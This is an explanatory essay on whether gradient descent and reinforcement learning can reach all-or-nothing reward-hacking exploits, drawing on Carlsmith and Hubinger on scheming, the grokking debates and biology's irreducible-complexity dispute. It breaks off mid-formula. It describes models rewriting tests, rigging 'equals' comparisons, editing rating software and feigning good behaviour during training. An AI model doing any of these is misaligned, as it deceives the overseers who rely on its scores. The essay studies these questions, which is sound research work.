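# Can gradient descent find exploits that have no gradually improving path?

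## What does gradient descent need in order to move towards an exploit?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection between two simple processing units. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce a number that measures the network's errors. The standard method for choosing these adjustments is gradient descent.

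Training lowers a number that never captures everything the designers care about, so a network can sometimes score well in a way they did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the unintended method is an exploit, or loophole. Some exploits improve the score gradually as the network gets better at them. An all-or-nothing exploit improves it only when all its parts are in place. Gradient descent makes small changes, each chosen for its immediate effect on the score, so some people argue that it cannot assemble an all-or-nothing exploit. Whether they are right depends on exactly what gradient descent responds to and on the kind of training.

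### The update rule

Large networks have very many weights: Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a language model with a trillion of them. The loss is the number that training tries to lower, and every setting of the weights has one. It helps to think of the loss as the height of a landscape in which each weight is one direction of travel. The gradient is then a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased and all the others stayed put. Gradient descent repeats a single rule:

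> new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once. It moves each weight in the direction that would lower the loss, and moves it further when the slope is steeper.

The reason this works is short enough to give in full. Over a small distance, the loss changes by roughly slope times distance, added up over all the weights. The rule moves each weight by minus the step size times its own slope, so each weight contributes minus the step size times its slope squared. The sum of the squared slopes is the squared length of the gradient. Hence

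> change in loss ≈ − step size × (length of gradient)²

If two weights have slopes of 3 and 4 and the step size is 0.01, the weights move by −0.03 and −0.04, and the loss falls by about 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If both slopes were a thousand times smaller, the same step size would reduce the loss by a millionth as much.

The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer, because the slope changes along the way. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) bounds the error by a term that grows with the square of the step size. Halving the step therefore halves the predicted drop in loss but quarters the error bound, so a small enough step lowers the loss whenever the gradient is not zero.

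In practice, training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small sample of the data at each step. The estimate is right on average, but each one contains sampling noise. Bottou and colleagues show that this noise leaves the expected gain in the formula unchanged but adds to the error term, which can outweigh the gain, so some SGD steps increase the loss. They also point out that the next weights depend only on the current weights, the sample and the step size. Many optimisers also keep a memory of recent gradients, but those were computed at weights that training has already visited. No part of the procedure searches distant weights for a better score, so a distant exploit affects the update only if it changes the gradient at the current weights.

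### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Language models go through this process in stages. In pretraining, the network reads text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is low when the network gave a high probability to the actual next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the resulting model has learned grammar, a great many facts and some ability to reason. Because the text supplies the right answer, the gradient can raise the probability of a continuation that the network would almost never have produced on its own.

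Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later and has no such answer sheet. The model attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is called the reward. The same update rule applies, with the negative of the reward as the loss and a gradient estimated from the model's own rollouts. For mathematics and programming, the scorer is often an automatic check.

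A common version of RL draws several rollouts for the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (Zeng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight. If one rollout out of eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 1/8, and training makes the successful rollout more likely and the other seven less likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the group contributes no gradient. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) notes that in this kind of RL, unlike in training on worked examples, the model generates all of its own training data, including the correct solutions.

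### An exploit in a coding task

Suppose a company uses RL to train a model to repair faulty programs. Each task comes with tests that run the repaired program and compare its output with the expected output. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A model that can edit the test files can also get a reward of 1 without fixing the program, by deleting the failing tests or rewriting them to accept any output.

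AI models have tampered with the code that scores them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints notes that OpenAI models wrote to themselves during training. In one, a model plans to make the checking function return "true" whatever the input. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes finished models raising their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

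Deleting a test is a poor example of an all-or-nothing exploit because a model that can already program can do it with one command. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a more intricate exploit. Instead of returning a number, the model's program returns an object for which the model has defined "equals" so that every comparison comes out true. A test that checks whether the result equals 7 then passes. The test still fails if the program builds the object but returns an ordinary wrong number, or if it returns an object without the altered "equals", so under a pass-or-fail reward the model gets no reward for half of the exploit.

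### Barriers, plateaus and behaviour the model never tries

People who doubt that training can find such an exploit often say "there is no gradient towards it", which can describe three different situations.

A barrier is a region of higher loss between the present weights and better ones. In a toy example, two weights *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 3, measure how far the network has developed the two parts of an exploit, and the loss is *a* + *b* − *ab*. The first two terms penalise each part separately (for useless extra code, say, where training penalises length), and the product term rewards having both. The loss is 0 at the start, where both weights are 0. It rises to 1 when both are 1, returns to 0 when both are 2, and falls to −3 when both are 3, which is much better than the start. But at the start the slope for each weight is +1, so gradient descent keeps both at 0. Every route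 from there to the exploit passes through a loss of at least 1.

Something has to push the weights uphill to get them over a barrier. Noise in SGD might do this, but here it would have to push the sum of the two weights past 2 before descent led to the exploit rather than back to the start. A change in the task or the data might also remove the barrier, for instance if one part of the exploit became useful for honest work and no longer raised the loss. A real network also has many more than two weights, and changing some of the others may provide a path around the barrier.

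A plateau is a region where the loss hardly changes in any direction. Suppose the same toy network has no penalty for the parts, and the exploit lowers the loss only when both weights exceed 2. There is then no barrier, but the loss is flat from the start to the edge of the region where the exploit works, so the gradient is zero and the update rule leaves the weights unchanged. If the slope is tiny but not zero, progress is very slow, because the formula squares the gradient's already small length. Time and random drift can get a network off a plateau, but drift in many dimensions is unlikely to hit a small target. It helps much more if a cruder version of the exploit also lowers the loss a little, because that creates a slope for gradient descent to follow.

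The remaining obstacle arises in RL, where a model gets no reward for behaviour it has never tried. The average reward over everything the model might do may well slope towards the exploit, because a language model gives almost any string of text some probability above zero. Training has no access to that average. It has a finite batch of rollouts, and until one of them contains the exploit, the estimated gradient carries no information about what the exploit would earn. Once one does, the situation changes abruptly: training reinforces the whole successful sequence, and it does not matter that half of it would have earned nothing. (The exploit still has to beat something. In a group where the other seven rollouts pass honestly, a rollout that cheats its way to a pass gains no advantage.)

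Taking more rollouts is a weak way to find an exploit that the model never samples. Zeng and colleagues observe that extra rollouts from the same model come from the same distribution and tend to repeat the same lines of thought, and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) argues that rare correct solutions remain unlikely to appear even in large batches. Changing what the model is likely to try is more effective. Zeng and colleagues nudged the network's internal activity in different directions during sampling, which raised average accuracy on six tests of visual mathematics by 5.41 percentage points over the ordinary method with the same number of rollouts. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) uses a second model to study the rollouts and rewrite the instructions, and reports that RL then succeeded even on tasks where the reward had started at zero. Both methods were meant to find honest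 solutions, but widening the range of attempts does not exclude exploits.

RL can also amplify a behavior that is very rare at first, as long as it sometimes occurs. Tang and colleagues began RL from a pretrained model that seldom wrote out its reasoning step by step, and training amplified the few instances until long reasoning became the normal style. How often a model's first attempts include an exploit depends heavily on its pretraining.

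### A way down, and whether training takes it

Even where a descending path exists, training may not follow it. Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, studied networks of a common type with random starting weights. They proved that, under mild conditions, a wide enough network very probably starts at a point from which a continuous path leads down to the lowest possible loss without ever rising. They do not guarantee that SGD finds this path. Gradient descent takes the steepest way down from its current point, which may lead somewhere else, such as to an honest solution that is good enough to flatten the slope. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the lowest point is an exploit.

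Gradient descent also needs enough time to reach an exploit. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs smooth loss functions on which plain gradient descent has to pass a series of saddle points, which are nearly flat spots where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Each saddle point delays it longer than the one before, by a constant factor. If the first delay were one step and each later one twice the last, forty in a row would take about a trillion steps. On the same functions, a version of gradient descent that adds an occasional small random push gets through in a manageable time. These functions are worst cases built for a proof, so they are weak evidence of how often real training meets such delays. They do show that gradient descent can be bound to get somewhere eventually and still take too long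 for that to matter in practice. However, SGD takes noisy steps of finite length, so the lack of a strictly descending path does not prove that training will never reach an exploit.

### Exploits in the weights and exploits worked out on the job

The exploits discussed so far are habits that training builds into the weights and that the model brings to every task. A model can also find an exploit while working on a task, by reading error messages, reasoning about how the tests work and trying things, without any change to its weights.

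Zhong and colleagues ran experiments of this sort. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description, so that a function that should return 2 for a certain input had to return 3 to pass. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass was a cheat. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, passed 76% of the tasks in one set, which was based on repairs to real software. On a related set, letting the models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. The rate may have risen because failure prompts models to search for loopholes, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, or only because more submissions give a cheat more chances to work.

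The shape of the loss landscape around an exploit of this kind hardly matters. Gradient descent only has to produce a model that programs well and tries alternatives when stuck, and those abilities are presumably rewarded on honest tasks long before they are fully developed. But the cheating rates in *ImpossibleBench* don't show where any given trick came from. The models had already been through their developers' training, and a rigged "equals" looks the same in the transcript whether the model devised it on the spot or had been rewarded for it before.

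## How does the argument run, and who has made it?

The argument that training cannot find an all-or-nothing exploit has three premises:

1. Some exploits need many coordinated changes to the weights.
2. No subset of those changes improves the score.
3. Gradient descent moves the weights only where small changes improve the score.

The conclusion is that gradient descent will not reach these exploits.

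Most people who have argued along these lines were writing about something other than reward hacking. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* (2023), asked whether training could turn a well-behaved AI into one that only pretends to be well-behaved. Others asked how a network swaps one algorithm for another, or whether AI developers should think like computer security experts.

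### What the premises have to mean

The premise about gradient descent is the most secure of the three. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes gradient descent as first-order, stateless and local. It is first-order because it uses the slope of the loss for each weight and ignores how changing one weight would alter the effect of changing another. It is stateless, so it cannot trade a higher loss now for a lower one later. It is local because the slopes depend only on the loss immediately around the current weights, so a sharp change in the loss just beyond that has no effect on them, however large the next step is. The essay covers learning from a fixed dataset and treats RL as a different case.

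The premise that no subset of an exploit's parts lowers the loss is less clear than it looks, because gradient descent changes every weight slightly at once instead of adding whole parts one at a time. Suppose the weights *a* and *b* measure the strength of an exploit's two parts, and the loss is −*ab*. Neither part lowers the loss without the other, because changing one weight has no effect while the other is 0. If both weights start at exactly 0, gradient descent never changes them. But training usually starts from random weights. If both start at 0.01, the slope for each is −0.01, so even these weak versions of the two parts give gradient descent a direction. With a step size of 0.1, every step multiplies both weights by 1.1, and after about fifty steps they are a hundred times larger.

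A small penalty on each part would have prevented this, as in the earlier example of a barrier. If every unit of *a* or *b* also added 0.02 to the loss, both weights would shrink to 0. So the argument requires that no small change lowers the loss, even when all the weights move together, which is a stronger condition than each part being useless on its own.

The argument also requires that no other route to the exploit exists. An exploit may be ten specific changes away from the present weights, but training might make seven of them for unrelated reasons, or reach a different set of weights that carries out the same exploit.

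Most replies to the argument attack the premise that no subset of the required weight changes improves reward. The biochemist Michael Behe made a similar claim about evolution, and his critics answered that the parts of a complex system can be useful for something else first. In machine learning, a crude version of an exploit may earn partial reward, or a network with billions of weights may have a gradually improving path that nobody thought to look for. In RL, a small change that makes the complete exploit slightly more likely may raise expected reward even though half the exploit earns none. Other replies challenge the premise that the exploit needs many coordinated weight changes, because pretraining may already have supplied most of the parts, or the model may put them together by reasoning at run time. One objection to the premise about gradient descent is that noise in SGD can carry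 the weights across a small barrier or plateau.

### Gold coins now and gold coins for ever

Carlsmith writes about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Scheming resembles an all-or-nothing exploit because it combines a goal that reaches beyond the current task, an understanding of the training process, and reasoning that connects the two. A long-term goal improves the score by this route only if the model also works out that behaving well now will serve that goal.

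His main example comes from *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022). Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, imagines a model that has learned to care about gold coins in the current episode, the period over which training rewards its behaviour. The designers want something more complicated, so the model loses some reward. By this stage it also understands that it is in training and what its designers want. Hubinger argues that a short modification, making the model care about gold coins for ever, would now raise its score to the best its understanding allows. The model would then have a reason to do exactly what the designers want during training, since training would otherwise change its goal, and it could pursue coins afterwards. He thinks correcting the original goal would take much longer, because each refinement would bring a smaller improvement than the last.

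Carlsmith objects that SGD can reach the better goal only through a series of tiny changes to the weights, each of which raises the reward, and it is not clear that such a series exists. Removing a goal's time limit may not be a small change to the network, even though it takes few words to describe. The obvious gradual path would be to lengthen the model's time horizon a little at a time, but Carlsmith points out that a slightly longer horizon may not produce any scheming if the model expects that training could still modify it throughout that period.

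Suppose a model can either take a coin that its designers want it to leave, or leave it and collect 100 coins a thousand episodes later. Each episode of delay multiplies the value of a coin to the model by a factor *d*, between 0 and 1. Leaving the coin is worthwhile only if 100 × *d*¹⁰⁰⁰ is greater than 1, so *d* must exceed about 0.995. At 0.99, the 100 later coins are worth only about 0.004 of a coin now. Training could raise *d* from 0 to 0.99 without changing what the model does, so none of those changes would earn any reward. The loss stays on a plateau until *d* passes the threshold, then drops suddenly. If the model chose partly at random, the drop would be less sudden, because the chance of leaving the coin would rise gradually as *d* approached the threshold. But the slope at *d* = 0.5 would still be far too small to matter.

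The intermediate goals could also reduce the model's reward. Carlsmith notes that training penalises a longer-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward in the current episode. A model that cares about the next ten episodes might spend effort on coins that don't count in training, and score worse than it did before. Its score would then have to fall before it could move from one goal to the other.

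Carlsmith also doubts that goals are easy to replace. Hubinger's modification keeps the model's existing reasoning and directs it toward a more distant goal. Carlsmith asks whether a tiny adjustment to the strength of a man's synapses could turn him from someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future. He thinks a small enough adjustment could not, partly because much more than a separate "goal" would have to change. If training also has to build the reasoning that scheming requires, even more has to develop at once.

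Carlsmith calls this a "relatively strong objection". He says people have poor intuitions about what small improvements can reach in a space with very many dimensions, and gives the mistaken belief that eyes could not evolve as an example. He also passes on a suggestion from Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, that SGD may work as well as it does because high-dimensional spaces often contain routes that nobody would have expected.

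The objection applies only to long-term goals that training creates *because* they lead to scheming. A model might come to want gold coins over all future time because nothing in its early training distinguished that goal from wanting coins now. Once the model understood its situation, the goal could start to motivate scheming, and no earlier training step would have needed scheming to raise the reward. Carlsmith also describes a mixed case, in which one of a model's many drives happens to produce a little scheming. Once that scheming works, SGD can gradually give the drive more influence, since each increase raises the reward. An exploit in a coding task could arise the same way if training had already rewarded all the skills it combines when the model used them for honest programming.

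The argument also assumes that the route training takes affects where it ends up. Hubinger contrasts this with the view that similar training runs converge on much the same solution whatever happens along the way. As evidence that the route matters, he cites copies of the language model BERT that received further training on the same data and then behaved very differently on new tasks. He adds that such variation is especially common in RL, where identical set-ups sometimes succeed and sometimes learn almost nothing. As evidence for convergence, he cites grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns a rule that also works on examples it has never seen. Hubinger leaned slightly towards convergence. For reward hacking, however, the variation between RL runs is the more relevant evidence, and it suggests that the route does matter.

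### From one multiplication method to another

Grokking also led to the most concrete exchange about whether gradient descent can move between algorithms. Quintin Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, proposed an explanation of why a network that has memorised its examples would go on to learn a general rule. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. In his account, each training example strengthens the circuits that handle it correctly. Only one example strengthens a memorised answer, whereas many strengthen a general circuit, so the general circuit eventually takes over.

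A commenter objected that the network also has to remove the old circuit, which lowers accuracy while that circuit is still contributing. Many metals stay divided into small crystal grains even though a single large crystal would have less energy, because the atoms would first have to pass through a higher-energy state. Perhaps networks get stuck in the same way. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because a network with many weights has few points where every slope is zero, so there should almost always be some direction that weakens the old circuit and strengthens the new one without really increasing the loss.

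The first commenter, who was thinking of chip design, replied that it is easy to see how small changes could turn one implementation of an algorithm into another, but much harder to see how they could turn a cascaded-adder multiplier into a Karatsuba multiplier without making it worse on the way.

A cascaded-adder multiplier works much like long multiplication. To multiply 23 by 14, it forms four products and adds them: 200 + 80 + 30 + 12 = 322. Karatsuba's method needs only three multiplications of single digits: 2 × 1 = 2, 3 × 4 = 12, and (2 + 3) × (1 + 4) = 25. Subtracting the first two results from 25 leaves 11, the number of tens, so the answer is 200 + 110 + 12 = 322. Without the subtraction, the method gives 200 + 250 + 12 = 462. A multiplier that uses the sums in brackets but omits the subtraction is therefore worse than either complete design.

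The same commenter's other example was a one-megabyte memory chip, whose storage array has millions of connections. Changing any one of them makes the chip worse. Adding a row of cells and removing a column might improve it, but that takes many changes at once. So having many adjustable parts does not guarantee a gradual way to improve. The commenter said the optimistic argument treats the weights as independent. If each of a hundred directions had an independent, even chance of being blocked, all hundred would be blocked about once in 10³⁰ cases. But training adjusts the weights to work together, so the chances of being blocked are no longer independent. The other commenter still expected enough independence in large networks to make such traps rare.

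The chip is an imperfect comparison because each wire is either connected or not, so the chip has no equivalent of the faint versions of *a* and *b* that gave gradient descent a direction in the example above.

To show how a network might change algorithms smoothly, the more optimistic commenter suggested that it could run both and blend their outputs:

> output = *a* × (cascaded-adder result) + (1 − *a*) × (Karatsuba result)

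If *a* falls gradually from 1 to 0, the network moves from the old method to the new one. Both methods return 322, so every mixture of them returns 322 and the loss never rises. The network has to be large enough for the two methods to use separate weights, and the commenter admitted that two multiplication algorithms were unlikely to develop in it spontaneously. The objector replied that this does not get from the old method to the new one, because the network starts with both and prunes away the old one. The objector compared it to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains, from the start, a smaller one that could learn the task by itself.

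The rejoinder is right about the formula. The slope for every weight inside the Karatsuba circuit contains the factor 1 − *a*, which is zero when *a* is 1, so a circuit that does not affect the output gets no training. If *a* is slightly below 1 and the half-built circuit returns 462, the mixture is wrong, and gradient descent pushes *a* back up, which reduces the new circuit's effect on the output. It also adjusts the circuit's own weights to reduce the error as fast as possible, but this need not lead to Karatsuba's method. Even when both circuits are finished, the loss is the same for every value of *a*, so something else has to lower *a*. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would do so if the new circuit worked with smaller weights.

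Hubinger gave a similar answer about a different case from the gold-coin modification. Someone asked him whether a model learning to aim at whatever its designers want could gradually replace its crude early goals. He said a new circuit could develop alongside the old ones, outperform them, and slowly take control. This doesn't explain how the new circuit becomes good enough to take over.

Pope thought that general circuits form when small circuits, each of them useful, grow into larger ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, agreed that most networks probably learn this way, but suggested that grokking happens precisely where this can't happen, because nothing useful lies between memorising the answers and finding the true rule. If so, gradient descent can sometimes reach a solution that has no cruder version. This would not mean that the loss had to rise first,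 because the new circuit could have been getting stronger in small steps while the memorised answers still accounted for most of the network's performance.

A weaker form of the original argument applies even when a gradually improving path to the exploit exists. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that once training has found a reasonably good strategy, refining it is easier than replacing it with a new one, even a simpler one. A model that already solves most of its tasks honestly might keep improving its honest method and never develop the exploit.

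### Is training like an attacker?

Computer security experts have to assume that someone will look for any hole in their system. A flaw that depends on five unlikely conditions is still dangerous, because an attacker who works out what they would achieve together can try to bring them about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will almost certainly end humanity, thinks AI developers need to think the same way.

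Pope (2023) disagreed in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argued that developers training an AI to have good values usually face no intelligent adversary searching for flaws in their method. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. In his view, gradient descent does not learn to defeat a training technique, so a technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time does not get worse with use. He made exceptions for users who try to trick a finished model and for an AI that is already misaligned.

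He was not writing about all-or-nothing exploits, but the contrast helps the case against gradient descent finding them, because gradient descent, unlike a human attacker, cannot start from the payoff and work backwards to the parts.

In the discussion of the post, Pope repeated that training itself is not an adversary, and said that large pretrained models had brought enormous progress in building AI that does not game its specifications. A commenter agreed that training is neutral but described it as a search for a program that does well on a particular loss and dataset. Such a search can find a program that exploits a flaw, even though nothing was looking for the flaw. The program may also itself be an adversary, so developers need to think about what they are searching for before they start.

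The commenter's description is accurate, but it doesn't settle which flaws the search can find. Gradient descent follows slopes, so it may not find a flaw that no slope leads to. In RL, however, the model generates the attempts, and a capable model can work backwards from a reward, much as an attacker does. Even without bad values, it can try a shortcut when a task is too hard.

### After the first attempt

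Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, considered what would follow from such an attempt in Cold Takes' *Appendices* (2022), which accompanied her essay on how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. She imagined a capable model called Alex, which a company trains with human ratings. Alex might find a security hole that lets it edit the record of its actions before the raters see it, or it might alter the rating software so that it records a "thumbs down" as a "thumbs up". Hacks like these can easily be all-or-nothing, since gaining access to the server earns no reward until the altered code works. But Cotra pointed out that if Alex tried one, even as an exploratory action, the reward would immediately strengthen whatever inclinations had led Alex to try it.

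Her point exposes an ambiguity in the premise that no subset of the hack's parts earns reward. The parts are actions, but gradient descent changes weights. Suppose the hack takes five actions, and Alex takes each with a probability of 10% once it has taken the previous ones. The complete hack then occurs in one attempt out of 100,000. A small change to the weights that raises each probability to 11% makes the complete hack about 61% more likely, which raises the average reward a little even though no action earns reward by itself. As with the loss −*ab*, several small quantities multiply together, and increasing any of them helps as long as none is zero. Training still cannot estimate this slope until its sample includes a successful attempt.

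Cotra considered hacking of this kind more speculative than subtler ways of exploiting the raters' biases. Opportunities might be rare, and ordinary ways of earning a high rating might be easier. People would also regard a hack as a blatant violation and penalise it if they found out, which Alex would probably know. But she doubted that a later penalty would always undo what the first reward had strengthened. Her argument starts from a successful attempt, which would take Alex about 100,000 tries on average in the five-action example.

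## What does the dispute over irreducible complexity in biology show?

Biologists debated a version of this question long before large language models existed. In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), Michael Behe called a system irreducibly complex if it has several well-matched parts that contribute to one basic function, and removing any one of them makes the system effectively stop working. His everyday example was a mousetrap, which catches no mice if its platform, spring, hammer, catch or holding bar is missing. His best-known biological example was the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail with a molecular motor at its base, which many bacteria use to swim. Behe argued that natural selection could not have built such a system gradually, because an incomplete one would have been useless, and he inferred that an intelligent designer had built it.

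Biologists overwhelmingly reject this conclusion. In a 2005 case about teaching intelligent design in schools, a US federal court found that peer-reviewed research had refuted Behe's claim. But some of the biologists' reasons rely on features of evolution that gradient descent lacks.

Behe's definition describes a finished system, but his conclusion is about how the system came to exist. In 2000 he proposed another definition, which counts the unselected steps on an evolutionary pathway, meaning mutations that the system needed but that selection did not favour when they occurred. The argument about exploits requires something like this later definition. One can easily check whether a finished coding exploit needs every part by deleting the parts one at a time, but this doesn't show how many unrewarded steps led to it, or whether another route had fewer.

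### How a helpful part becomes essential

The geneticist Hermann Muller described interlocking systems of this kind in 1918 and expected evolution to produce them. Suppose part A does a job badly by itself, and part B then appears and helps. Later, A changes so that it works well with B but no longer works alone. Removing either part now stops the system, although no step required two changes at once.

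*Layered entrenchment maintains essentiality in the evolution of Form I Rubisco complexes*, a study of an enzyme that plants use to capture carbon dioxide, describes the same sequence in groups of proteins that work together. A new protein joins a group that can function without it. The older proteins then lose the ability to function without the new one, which becomes "entrenched".

An exploit could develop the same way. Early in training, a model might write programs that solve the task and read the tests only to correct its last few mistakes. If training also rewarded short programs, the model might gradually write less of the solution and copy more of the expected answers. Eventually it would fail without access to the tests, even though reading them helped only a little at first.

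### Routes that Behe's argument leaves out

A part may have had a different job before it joined the system. The biologist Kenneth Miller pointed out that a mousetrap without its catch and holding bar still makes a tie clip. Mark Pallen and Nicholas Matzke (2006), in *From The Origin of Species to the origin of bacterial flagella*, made a similar argument about Behe's main example, the rotating tail called the flagellum. Several proteins at its base closely resemble those of a molecular syringe that some bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells. The syringe may well have descended from the flagellum, so it does not show how the flagellum evolved. But it does show that a subset of such parts can be useful without a rotating tail.

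A system may also have had supports that later disappeared. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith compared this to building a stone arch, which collapses if any of its main stones is missing. Builders hold the stones up with a wooden frame and remove it when the arch is complete. Someone who saw only the finished arch might conclude that all the stones had gone up at once.

Another route begins when a gene is accidentally duplicated. One copy keeps doing the original job while the other can change. Gregory Finnigan and colleagues reconstructed a case from fungi in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012). Fungal cells have a pump that includes a ring of six protein units. In most other organisms with this pump, the ring contains two kinds of protein, but in fungi it contains three, and yeast needs all of them. They inferred the sequence of the ancient protein whose gene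 had been duplicated, made it in the laboratory and put it into yeast, where it could do the work of both its descendants. Each descendant had lost the ability to fit into some positions in the ring, so the cell came to need both. The ring had gained an essential part, but there was no evidence that it worked better as a result.

Finally, changes with no effect on fitness can spread by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. Some stretches of RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions, can cut themselves out of a longer strand. In the mould *Neurospora*, a protein with an unrelated job also binds to some of these stretches and holds them in shape. On the neutral account, the protein's presence made some mutations harmless that would otherwise have stopped the RNA cutting itself out. Once these mutations had accumulated, the RNA could no longer cut itself out without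 the protein.

### Programs that evolved a complex function

The historical record of a living system has gaps, so biologists often have to infer the intermediate forms. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues avoided this problem in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) by studying computer programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed. Each program, or "digital organism", was a loop of instructions drawn from 26 types. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing. Organisms that performed certain logical operations received more processing time, so they could copy themselves faster.

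The hardest of the nine operations was EQU, short for "equals". It compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 where they match and a 0 where they differ. An organism got no reward if any digit was wrong. The organisms had only one logical instruction, *nand*, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and returns 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five uses of *nand*, plus other instructions to move data around, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's energy supply by 32, while the simpler operations multiplied it by 2 to 16.

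When all nine operations earned rewards, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50, even though these populations tested more genomes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). This does not prove that EQU could not evolve without the other rewards, because if each population had a 6% chance, all 50 would still fail about one time in twenty. But the difference between 23 successes and none is far too large to be luck.

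Lenski and colleagues also removed the reward for one or two of the simpler operations at a time. They ran ten populations under each of 36 such schemes, and EQU evolved in 124 of the 360, at least once under every scheme. The populations needed rewards for some simpler operations, but no single one was essential. If reward hacking works similarly, removing the reward for one intermediate step may do little to prevent an exploit while other steps are still rewarded.

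The finished function met Behe's 1996 definition of irreducible complexity. In the population that the researchers examined most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 destroyed the function. Its parent differed by a single mutation and could not perform EQU. The parent already had most of the instructions that EQU needed, and 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler operations.

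The route to EQU took 111 mutational steps, of which 45 increased fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 reduced it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One of those two came immediately before EQU and destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest rewarded operations. Only two organisms had the resulting genome. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, it lost that ability, so the harmful step had been necessary. The step just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 populations that evolved the function, and in three of those five it was also necessary.

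Simpler operations also served as temporary supports, like the wooden frame under an arch. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one operation the parent could perform.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that EQU never evolved without them. This defends evolution well, but it doesn't establish how often useful intermediates exist in other settings. A coding task with a pass-or-fail reward resembles the EQU-only environment if no part of the exploit helps with honest work. If the parts do help, the task is closer to the environment that also rewarded simpler functions.

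### Bacteria that learned to use citrate

In 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. The bacteria feed on glucose, but the liquid they grow in also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that no population evolved the ability to use citrate for more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. By generation 31,500, one population contained bacteria that could use it.

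The ability to use citrate may have needed a single mutation so rare that it could have appeared at any time, or earlier mutations may have first made it possible. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, tested these explanations by restarting evolution from different points in the population's history. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. They did appear among the descendants of later samples, significantly more often than a constant mutation rate would predict. Earlier mutations had therefore made the ability more likely to evolve, though it still evolved very rarely.

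The decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. The duplication placed a copy next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. At first the bacteria could use only a little citrate, but selection could now strengthen this weak ability in the ordinary way. Extra copies of the new arrangement improved it, and shortly after generation 33,000 the population grew several-fold.

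The experiment gives some support to both sides of the argument about exploits. One population found an innovation that needed several preparatory mutations, and an old part supplied much of what the innovation needed. However, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that only one of the twelve populations had done so after 30 years. A search can fail to find a workable route in the time available, even when the reward is large.

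### How a population crosses a fitness valley

The harmful mutation before EQU did not have to spread through the whole population, because one of its few carriers gained the next mutation first. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long such crossings take in organisms that reproduce without sex. In the simplest case, an advantage requires two mutations, and the first is useless or harmful alone. The expected waiting time, in generations, is

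> waiting time ≈ 1 / (*N* × *μ*₀ × *p*)

Here *N* is the number of individuals, *μ*₀ is the rate at which each acquires the first mutation, and *p* is the chance that a new carrier's descendants will acquire the second mutation and eventually take over. If *μ*₁ is the rate of the second mutation, *s* is the advantage of having both, and *δ* is the cost of having only the first, then

> *p* ≈ √(*μ*₁*s*) when the first mutation costs little or nothing
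>
> *p* ≈ *μ*₁*s* / *δ* when its cost is substantial

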